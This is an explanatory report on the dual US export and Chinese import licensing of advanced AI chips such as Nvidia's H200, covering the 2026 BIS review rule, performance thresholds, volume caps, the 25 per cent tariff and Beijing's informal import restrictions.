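# Reciprocal chip licensing between China and the United States

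## Why one chip sale needs two governments' approval

A large sale of advanced American artificial intelligence (AI) chips to a Chinese company needs an export licence from Washington and an import approval from Beijing. This reciprocal licensing dates from January 2026, when the United States began to weigh applications for certain chips on their merits after years of presuming they should be refused. Most of the trade is in Nvidia's H200 processor.

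By November 2026, American officials had approved many more AI chips for export to China than Beijing had approved for import. The United States had approved more than 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD, out of 3.4 million requested, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each, but Beijing had not approved imports at scale. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, Reuters reported (*Nvidia stops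 shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, AsiaOne, 2026).

### What the chips do, and how they compare

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions at the same time. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, holds billions of numbers called parameters. To predict the next word of a text, the chip converts the text into numbers and multiplies them by these parameters, layer by layer.

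Training builds the model. The chips run it over a vast body of text, measure the error in each prediction, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips must keep exchanging results, so the links between them matter as well as their individual speed. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests, with the parameters fixed. A single request takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular service handles millions a day.

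Memory matters because a chip can only multiply numbers that have reached it. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it to produce each new token (a word or part of a word). An H200 reads about 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it cannot produce a single answer faster than about 68 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is. Operators soften this limit by serving many users with each read of the model, but they cannot remove it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips beside the processor, is designed to raise the limit. HBM is also a main bottleneck in Chinese chip production, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024.

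The United States measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). The table lists chips from weakest to strongest, with each TPP calculated the same way from the manufacturer's peak figures.

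| Chip | Maker | TPP, approximate | Memory, gigabytes | Memory speed, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 2,400 | 96 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 12,800 | 128 | 3,200 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 15,800 | 141 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | AMD | 20,900 | 256 | 6,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | Nvidia | 36,000 | 180 | 8,000 |

How the chips rank depends somewhat on the job. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H200's computing power but more than 80 per cent of its memory speed, so it is poor for training but respectable for inference. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, comes fairly close to the H200 in computing power, though its memory is a third slower. Peak figures also leave out software. Reuters, in its report on the Hong Kong stock, judged that Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200's capabilities and that Nvidia's software made it particularly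 useful for training. The Next Web noted in its coverage of the May 2026 summit in Beijing that Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, was still under export controls.

### The two permissions

An export licence is permission from the US Commerce Department to send a controlled item to a named buyer abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The seller applies, and BIS may grant the application, refuse it or attach conditions. A licence doesn't oblige anyone to buy or sell. BIS normally keeps applications confidential, so the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, had to use a special power under the Act to release the figures for Nvidia and AMD.

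An import approval is permission from Chinese authorities for a Chinese company to buy foreign AI chips or bring them into the mainland. No single office in Beijing corresponds to BIS. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, oversees large investments, including data centres. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regulates the chip and telecommunications industries. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, handles security objections, and summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20. The Ministry of Commerce runs trade policy and negotiates with Washington. The customs service decides whether a shipment clears the border.

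It is hard to see from outside how these bodies divide the decision. Reuters asked the planning agency and the industry ministry for comment on the chips in Hong Kong, which is a modest hint about where the decision lies. BIS publishes the rules under which it grants licences, but much of what outsiders know about the Chinese permission comes from press accounts of what officials told companies. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described a system in August 2026 in which the Chinese authorities admitted limited numbers of chips one case at a time.

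### The American controls from 2022 to 2025

Until 2022 Nvidia could sell its best data-centre chips to most Chinese customers without a licence. On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed a licence requirement on chips that passed two thresholds at once, one for computing power and one for the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia stayed under the second threshold with the A800 and H800, which sold well in China and had slower links than the restricted A100 and H100 but most of their computing power.

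In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and set new limits based on computing power and on how densely a chip packs it, which restricted both products. Nvidia again designed a chip to comply, the H20, which kept fast memory but had a TPP of 2,368, below the new limits. Demand for weaker chips has outlasted those rules. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules.

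In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed licences for the H20, which had been exempt. By August the administration had agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Until then, export controls had rested on security arguments, and the government had not taken a share of the sales.

Allowing sales of the H200 was a larger step, because it has more than six times the H20's computing power. BIS had a presumption of denial for applications to sell it to China, meaning it would refuse them unless there was a strong reason to grant them. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. He offered AMD and Intel the same approach but excluded Blackwell. Reuters attributed the decision to his summit with President Xi Jinping that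 autumn and to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

The legal change came after the announcement, in January 2026, when the administration moved the H200 and the MI325X to case-by-case review, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. Under that review, officials judge each application on its facts, with no presumption of approval or denial.

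### What "reciprocal" means here

Reciprocal licensing means that the exporting and importing states each require their own permission for the same sale. It does not imply that the two governments have a treaty or that either approved the sale in exchange for the other's approval. The word "reciprocal" can be misread because the US government also uses it to describe tariffs and the general tone of its relations with Beijing.

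In its November report on Nvidia's halt, Reuters described a more definite arrangement, "a special licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing". If a written agreement exists, neither government appears to have published it, and it is not in the documents where one would expect to find it.

Trump and Xi reached a trade deal in South Korea in the autumn of 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists its terms at length, and two concern semiconductors. China would help restore trade from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and appliances, and would end its investigations of American chip companies. The terms do not mention the H200 or any other AI chip, and Trump's H200 announcement came about five weeks later.

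The White House's fact sheet on the May 2026 Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), has no AI chip terms either. It announces a joint Board of Trade, but only for "non-sensitive goods", which seems to exclude advanced processors. China's commerce ministry had published a separate account a day earlier, and the two differed enough for Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes* (2026) to call them "a tale of two readouts".

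The absence surprised people who follow the subject. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* pointed out that Huang had joined the American delegation at the last minute and that the impasse over the H200 was already well known. Yet Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls at the meeting. He called admitting H200s a "sovereign decision" for China, according to Hunnicutt (2026), reporting for Reuters. Washington had by then cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but no chips had been delivered. Trump told reporters that China had not approved the deliveries "because they chose not to". Neither man accused Beijing of breaking a promise, as they could have if it had agreed to admit a certain number of chips.

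The next summit, in Washington in September 2026, did not settle the matter. The two governments extended their trade truce by two months, which appeared to postpone discussion of technology restrictions until the next round of talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

Some evidence still supports Reuters' wording. Trump wrote in his December announcement that he had informed Xi of the decision and that Xi had "responded positively". The Next Web noted that Washington cleared H200 sales to several large Chinese companies in May, shortly after the two presidents met. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* treated the American easing on AI chips as part of a mutual de-escalation, along with China's suspension of its controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and motors.

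An informal understanding between the two governments is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing. Any such understanding is unlikely to have fixed quantities, because Washington licensed many chips and Beijing let in few. As of late November 2026, the public record supports a simpler description, in which each government must permit the sale and can refuse without consulting the other.

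### Why the chips stopped in Hong Kong

The US and Chinese permissions apply at different borders, and Hong Kong lies between them. In July 2020 Trump determined that the territory no longer had enough autonomy from Beijing to justify separate treatment, and that December BIS stopped listing it as a separate destination. A seller now needs the same US export licence to send an H200 to Hong Kong as to Shanghai. But Article 116 of the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document since 1997, makes it a separate customs territory, so goods that cross from Hong Kong into neighbouring Shenzhen pass through mainland customs as imports.

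The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200. Each chip then goes to the United States, where the importer pays a 25 per cent tariff and an independent laboratory tests it. BIS set out the testing condition in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Once the chip leaves for Hong Kong under a BIS licence, it is an export to China under American law but not yet an import under mainland customs law. It can stay in a warehouse for months while the buyer waits for Beijing's approval.

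The number of chips "China" has received depends on whether the count includes Hong Kong. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler counted the two territories together, as American export rules do. A mainland customs official would leave Hong Kong out. By November, the two counts would have differed by some 600,000 chips, based on the figure that Reuters obtained.

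The chips are hard to use where they are. James reported in August that Chinese buyers had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips for each company, outside the mainland. Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

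## How the American export licence works

A company that wants to sell an H200 to a Chinese buyer still needs a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still refuse it. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) changed the starting point of the review, but only for applicants who meet a long list of conditions. BIS issued the rule without asking for public comment, as the Export Control Reform Act allows, and it took effect on 15 January 2026. Kessler gave the official reason in a press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (BIS, 2026), arguing that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry.

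### The two thresholds

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A chip with the H20's modest computing power but the B200's memory bandwidth would not qualify, which makes sense because inference depends heavily on memory.

The exact definition of TPP appears, with a worked example, in the proclamation that set the accompanying tariff, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026):

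TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Data sheet figures normally include the doubling already, so a reader only has to multiply them by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

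The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 (989.5 × 16). The result is the same at 8 bits, where the chip runs twice as fast (1,979 × 8). AMD's MI325X performs 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 20,918. Both chips also pass the memory test, with bandwidths of 4,800 and 6,000 gigabytes a second. The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, fails both tests by a wide margin, with about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second.

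The definition of TPP excludes "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Nvidia also advertises the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity, which would give a TPP of about 31,700 and put the chip over the limit. AMD's chip is only 0.4 per cent below the limit. BIS named it in the rule as an example of a chip that qualifies, so officials probably chose 21,000 to let it through.

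### What the applicant must certify

An applicant that wants case-by-case review must supply certifications or commit to supplying them before export. Otherwise, the presumption of denial applies. The applicant must first report the chip's main specifications and how many units it has shipped to American customers, and explain any change to those specifications since launch.

Several conditions protect American buyers. The applicant certifies that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any order from a customer in the United States. This condition covers all of the applicant's advanced chips, so a late Blackwell delivery in Texas could hold up H200s for Shenzhen. The applicant also certifies that production for China will not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC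 makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related production processes, so Nvidia has to show, in effect, that the silicon wafers it uses for Chinese H200s would not otherwise have become Blackwell chips for Americans, which is hard for anyone outside the two companies to check.

The foundry condition does not mention memory, despite a global shortage. *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026), by the law firm Pillsbury, reports that Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department on 14 January that the shortage could make the conditions difficult to meet. His objection is more relevant to the promise not to delay American orders than to the foundry condition.

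The next conditions concern the buyer. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence use or user, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be under certain financial sanctions or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. Listed or sanctioned parties must also not be able to use the chips remotely over a network, so the applicant has to obtain a description of the buyer's customer-screening procedures and pass it to BIS.

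Many of the likely buyers rent out computing power through cloud businesses, so the rule has extra conditions for them. The applicant must give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent company is based in one of those places. For a Chinese cloud company, that could mean listing nearly every customer who rents an H200. The cloud company must also agree not to transfer the weights (the parameters that training produces) of models trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. It also may not give the prohibited military and blacklisted parties remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

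The condition on weights is awkward for a company like Alibaba, which sells cloud services and publishes many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition seems to bar publishing a model trained on licensed H200s, because BIS would not know who most of the downloaders are. The rule has no exception for open release, and it is unclear whether BIS meant to prohibit it.

The applicant then describes the physical security at the site where the chips will go. Finally, before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed are no higher than the applicant stated. The laboratory can test a sample it chooses. It must have its headquarters in the United States, be free of Chinese control and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. In its press release, the Bureau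 of Industry and Security (BIS) described the testing as a check on "performance and security", but the rule lists only measures of performance. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that rely on that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they name another.

BIS expected all this to add about 100 licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. But the law firm Pillsbury called the requirements onerous, and ArentFox Schiff warned in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) that exporters would incur costs just collecting the information needed to apply. An exporter that certifies this information may also be liable if it proves false.

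Meeting the conditions does not entitle the applicant to a licence. BIS and the other reviewing agencies still decide each case, and the rule gives them no test for choosing between applications whose certifications are in order, which leaves the officials in charge wide discretion. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

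### The volume cap

The applicant must also show that its exports of a chip to China and Macau will total no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The American total covers shipments from the chip's commercial launch to the date of the application.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to American customers and AMD has shipped 100,000 MI325Xs. Nvidia could then send up to 500,000 H200s to China, and AMD up to 50,000 MI325Xs. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expressed the cap as a share of product shipped, while the binding text uses aggregate TPP. For a single model, both measures give the same limit. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a million have a combined TPP of about 15.8 billion. Half of that is 7.9 billion, the combined TPP of about 500,000 H200s.

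The wording leaves some doubt about which chips count towards the Chinese total. The law firm Covington (2026) reads the cap as applying to chips "exported under the license". If each licence had its own 50 per cent allowance, two licences could together match all American shipments, and the cap would restrain very little. The introduction to the rule refers to aggregate shipments to China and Macau, which suggests a running total across all licences, and only that reading makes the cap a real limit. On that reading, if the cap covers all 879,000 chips in the House committee's figures and the sellers shipped every one, American customers must have received at least 1.76 million chips of the same models.

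This kind of cap favours chips that have already sold well in the United States. Nvidia's H200 had sold widely there before BIS wrote the rule. AMD's MI325X was the company's best product only briefly, because AMD announced it in October 2024 and introduced its successors the following June. American buyers have since moved to newer chips from both companies, so neither allowance is likely to grow much, but Nvidia's started out far larger.

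AMD cannot make up the difference by counting its other products, because the comparison is between shipments of the same chip. It could apply to export the older MI300X, which has the same computing power as the MI325X but slower memory, and would have its own allowance. A chip designed only for China would get almost no allowance. Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers in 2023, for example, and its allowance would be half of its negligible American sales. This prevents Nvidia from repeating its approach under the earlier controls, when it responded to each new threshold with a product just below it.

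BIS described the conditions as a way to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The cap serves that aim only for each chip model separately. It guarantees that American users have at least twice as many H200s as Chinese users have imported under licence, but it does not account for Chinese-made chips or for how many chips one buyer holds.

### Sales that still face a presumption of denial

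Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to shipments straight from a foreign factory, such as an H200 sent by TSMC from Taiwan to Shenzhen. It also applies to re-exports, such as a sale to China from a warehouse in Singapore, and to transfers between companies inside China. As Pillsbury pointed out, a foreign-made chip therefore has to enter the United States before it can qualify for case-by-case review.

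The rule on transfers affects the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. If the intended buyer gave up on getting Beijing's approval and sold its chips to another Chinese company, the sale would count as a transfer within the country. BIS would presume against approving it unless the licence already covered the new buyer.

Chinese-owned companies in other countries are also excluded. A Chinese company in Beijing can seek an H200 under case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial for the same chip. BIS did not explain in the rule why it treats them differently. Pillsbury noted that corporate structure can disqualify an application even if the subsidiary meets every other condition.

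For a time, some exporters were unsure whether sales to these subsidiaries needed a licence. BIS had introduced the requirement in November 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework's new requirements. BIS settled the question in guidance on 31 May 2026, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The licence requirement had been in force throughout, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig.

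### The limit for each buyer

The January rule limits how many chips of a given model can go to China but not how many a single company can buy. In March 2026 unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that officials were discussing a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company (*US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer*, 2026). AMD's chips would count towards the same limit. That would hurt AMD again, since a buyer that had taken 75,000 H200s could not buy any MI325Xs.

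By May the licences apparently included the limit that had been under discussion. Three people briefed on the licences told Reuters that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 H200s, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. With about ten approved companies, the licences would have allowed about 750,000 chips in total. In August James gave a higher figure of up to 100,000 per company. BIS may have raised the limit in the meantime, or one of the figures may be wrong.

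BIS seems never to have published the limit, and the agency's secrecy makes the discrepancy hard to resolve. Kessler testified in July that the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. The 75,000 figure therefore rests on unnamed sources, although two news organisations obtained it separately, two months apart. BIS can also write a different limit into the next licence without announcing a change, which it could not do if the limit were in a regulation.

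### How Washington takes a share

The government first asked for a share of sales of weaker chips. In July 2025 the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume exporting the H20 (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The arrangement that followed in August was for 15 per cent of sales of the H20 and of AMD's comparable chip, the MI308. Trump said that he had initially asked for 20 per cent. The arrangement had very little legal structure, and Nvidia told investors later in August that the government had not published a regulation to put it into effect.

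Trump wanted 25 per cent for the H200, and this time his administration used a tariff. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security, once the Commerce Department has investigated. On 14 January 2026, the day after BIS issued its rule, Trump used that power to impose a 25 per cent duty on a narrow range of chips. The duty and the rule took effect on the same day.

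An H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through American customs to reach the laboratory, and the importer then owes the duty. The rule requires testing in the "customs territory" of the United States, which apparently rules out a foreign trade zone, a site on American soil where companies can hold goods without formally importing them.

The White House proclamation defines the taxable chips by two narrow performance bands. One has a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, which fits the H200. The other has a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second, which fits the MI325X. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names both chips. The bands are much narrower than the licensing thresholds, as the table shows for five chips,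 using their makers' peak figures.

| Chip | TPP, approximate | Memory speed, gigabytes per second | Within the licensing thresholds | Within the tariff bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,900 | 5,300 | Yes | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

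An H100 or an MI300X could thus go to China under the same licensing policy without incurring this tariff, if BIS granted the licence. Both are older products, so the gap may matter little commercially, but it shows how closely the administration fitted the tariff to two other chips.

The duty is 25 per cent of the value that the importer declares to customs, whereas Trump announced 25 per cent of sales. The declared value can differ from what the Chinese buyer pays. If an importer declared $20,000 for a chip that later sold for $30,000, the duty would be $5,000, or about 17 per cent of the sale price.

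Importers may even be able to avoid the duty altogether. The proclamation rules out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods, but it leaves in place the part of the tariff schedule that covers goods entering temporarily for testing. Under that procedure, the importer posts a bond and pays no duty if the goods leave in time. Pillsbury suggested that this might be available for AI chips. If many importers used it, the government would lose the revenue that the arrangement seems designed to raise, so the administration would have a strong reason to stop them.

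### Whether this is an export tax

The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied the ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge depended on the cargo's value, which had little to do with the cost of the harbour services exporters used. The Export Control Reform Act separately bars the government from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

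The 15 per cent arrangement was vulnerable on both grounds, because the companies were to pay a share of their export revenue in order to get licences. It would be a weak defence to call the payments voluntary because Nvidia and AMD had agreed to them, since the companies could not sell without a licence from the government.

The tariff gives the government a better legal argument. Formally it is a duty on imports, which the Constitution permits, and the importer owes it when the chip enters the country, even if the Chinese buyer later cancels. Customs collects the money, and BIS charges nothing for the application. The Supreme Court has also read Section 232 broadly, holding in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976) that the president could use it to charge licence fees on imported oil.

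Critics can answer that the tariff is an import duty in name only. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector, which leaves very little except chips bound for export. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, concludes that the tariff appears to implement Trump's promised fee and would be unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country. The national security reasoning is also strained. Section 232 addresses imports that threaten the United States, and these chips enter mainly because BIS requires them to.

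The government could point out that the exemptions have gaps. The proclamation defines an American data centre as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A commercial operator with a smaller site might therefore owe the duty on H200s that never leave the country, unless another exemption applied. A court could treat that as evidence that the duty is a genuine import duty, though it would probably ask how often anyone had paid it.

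The tariff largely answers the objection about licence fees. The constitutional objection is stronger, because in practice the charge falls almost entirely on exports, and the Supreme Court has been willing to disregard what a charge is called. No court seems to have ruled on this objection. Nvidia and AMD, which pay the charge, are best placed to sue, but they have an obvious reason not to antagonise the department that grants their licences.

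### Changes since January

As of early December 2026, the main terms of the licensing rule and the tariff appeared unchanged. BIS's guidance in May restated an existing requirement. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. That rule applies to chips outside China. Bills in Congress that would tighten the licensing of direct sales had not become law.

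The tariff is more likely to change. Trump asked the Commerce Department for an update on the data-centre chip market by 1 July, to help him decide whether to modify the duty. The department had not published one by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Much depends on the data-centre exemption, which let $143.2 billion of processing units enter the United States almost untaxed in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said the administration wants a broad semiconductor tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). In late November, US trade officials left semiconductors out of a new set of proposed tariffs because Section 232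 already covered them, the South Korean newspaper ETNews reported (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*).

If Trump ended the data-centre exemption, sellers of H200s to China would still owe 25 per cent. However, the government's legal position would improve, because the duty would also fall on chips that stay in the United States.

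## How China approves, limits and conditions imports

As of early December 2026, the Chinese government appeared to have published nothing comparable to BIS's January rule. Its officials have instructed companies in meetings or passed orders through the customs service, and most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources in news reports. The usual Chinese term for such oral instruction is "window guidance". Companies seldom ignore it, because they need the same ministries' goodwill for their next data centre.

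There is little doubt that China restricts chip imports. Lutnick said in May 2026 that Beijing "has not let them … buy the chips", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. The same month Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company did not know whether China would allow any imports, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The terms of the restriction are much less certain. Chinese ministries have mostly not answered reporters' questions, and the Chinese embassy in Washington has replied with general statements about cooperation and supply chains.

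The table lists the main measures in the order they became known. Most of the coverage repeats a few reports by Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times and The Information, so the number of articles overstates the evidence.

| Reported | Measure | How officials conveyed it | Whom it binds | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D | Internet regulator told companies | Large technology companies | Three |
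| November 2025 | Only Chinese chips in state-funded data centres | Unpublished guidance | New projects with any state money | Two |
| 7 January 2026 | Pause H200 orders | Request to companies | Some technology companies | Number not given |
| 13–14 January 2026 | Buy H200s only when "necessary" | Meetings with officials | Technology companies at the meetings | Two for The Information, three for Reuters |
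| 14 January 2026 | No H200s through customs | Instruction to customs agents | Apparently all importers | Three |
| Late January 2026 | Purchases approved, with conditions to follow | Permission to individual companies | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek | Three for the first three companies, two for DeepSeek |
| July 2026 | Limited purchases on application | Officials told companies | Selected AI companies | Two for The Information, one for the South China Morning Post |
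| August 2026 | Most chips to stay outside the mainland | Regulators told companies | Companies with American-licensed chips | Two |

### The instructions of 2025

Beijing first discouraged purchases of chips weaker than the H200. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025, just as Washington agreed to license the H20, Chinese officials were pressing companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia's products. Tom's Hardware described guidance that month that steered state-backed bodies and infrastructure projects away from the H20 and led to widespread cancellations.

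In September the Cyberspace Administration told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report that Bloomberg Law summarised in *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The RTX Pro 6000D is a workstation chip that companies can also use for AI, and several had planned to buy tens of thousands. The Financial Times at first described an order covering all of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word "all", and Bloomberg corrected its story to match. The report is therefore evidence of a ban on one product, though the headlines suggested a broader ban.

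Chinese regulators issued guidance ordering new data centre projects that had received any state funds to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two people cited in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The guidance covered the H20, as well as the H200 and B200, which the United States barred from China at the time but which grey-market dealers sold there.

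The order could affect a large part of the market. Most Chinese data centres have had some state funding, and AI projects have received more than $100 billion of it since 2021, according to Reuters. The order also affects private companies, one of which suspended a state-funded project in a northwestern province before breaking ground. But the two people did not identify the body that issued the order, and they said it was unclear whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. Nothing since then indicates that Beijing has withdrawn it. A company could therefore get permission to import an H200 but be unable to install it in a data centre that a local government helped to fund.

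### The H200 pause in December and January

Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025 forced Beijing to decide whether to allow imports of a much better chip, the H200. Regulators were already discussing an approval process in which buyers would explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Trivium China (2025). Two people told Reuters that officials held emergency meetings on the H200 on 10 December (*Nvidia considers increasing H200 chip output due to robust China demand*, reposted by LexisNexis). The officials did not reach a decision at those meetings.

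In the first full week of January, Chinese officials asked some companies to halt their H200 orders while the government considered whether to allow the chip and on what terms. RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*, citing The Information, reported that the aim was to stop companies from stockpiling before a decision. On 13 January, the day BIS issued its rule, officials called technology companies to meetings and told them to buy H200s only when "necessary". Kachwala, relaying The Information's account for Reuters, reported that the directive was "deliberately vague" and that officials would approve purchases in special circumstances, such as university research. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) pointed out that the vagueness left officials room to loosen the restriction later without reversing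 it.

That week the customs authorities told customs agents, the brokers who file import declarations, that the H200 could not enter the country. This was a blunter measure, since it would stop a chip at the border even if its buyer considered it necessary. One person quoted in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* called the officials' wording "so severe that it is basically a ban for now". Officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the ban was formal or temporary, and Reuters could not find out whether it covered existing orders. The Financial Times separately reported blocked shipments in a story that LexisNexis carried, so the customs block is one of the better-supported measures in the table.

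It was probably a temporary measure while officials worked out a quota. Nikkei Asia reported on 15 January that the central government was drafting rules on the total volume of foreign AI chips that companies could buy (summarised by Business Recorder in *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips*). Officials did not publish those rules and may not have finished them.

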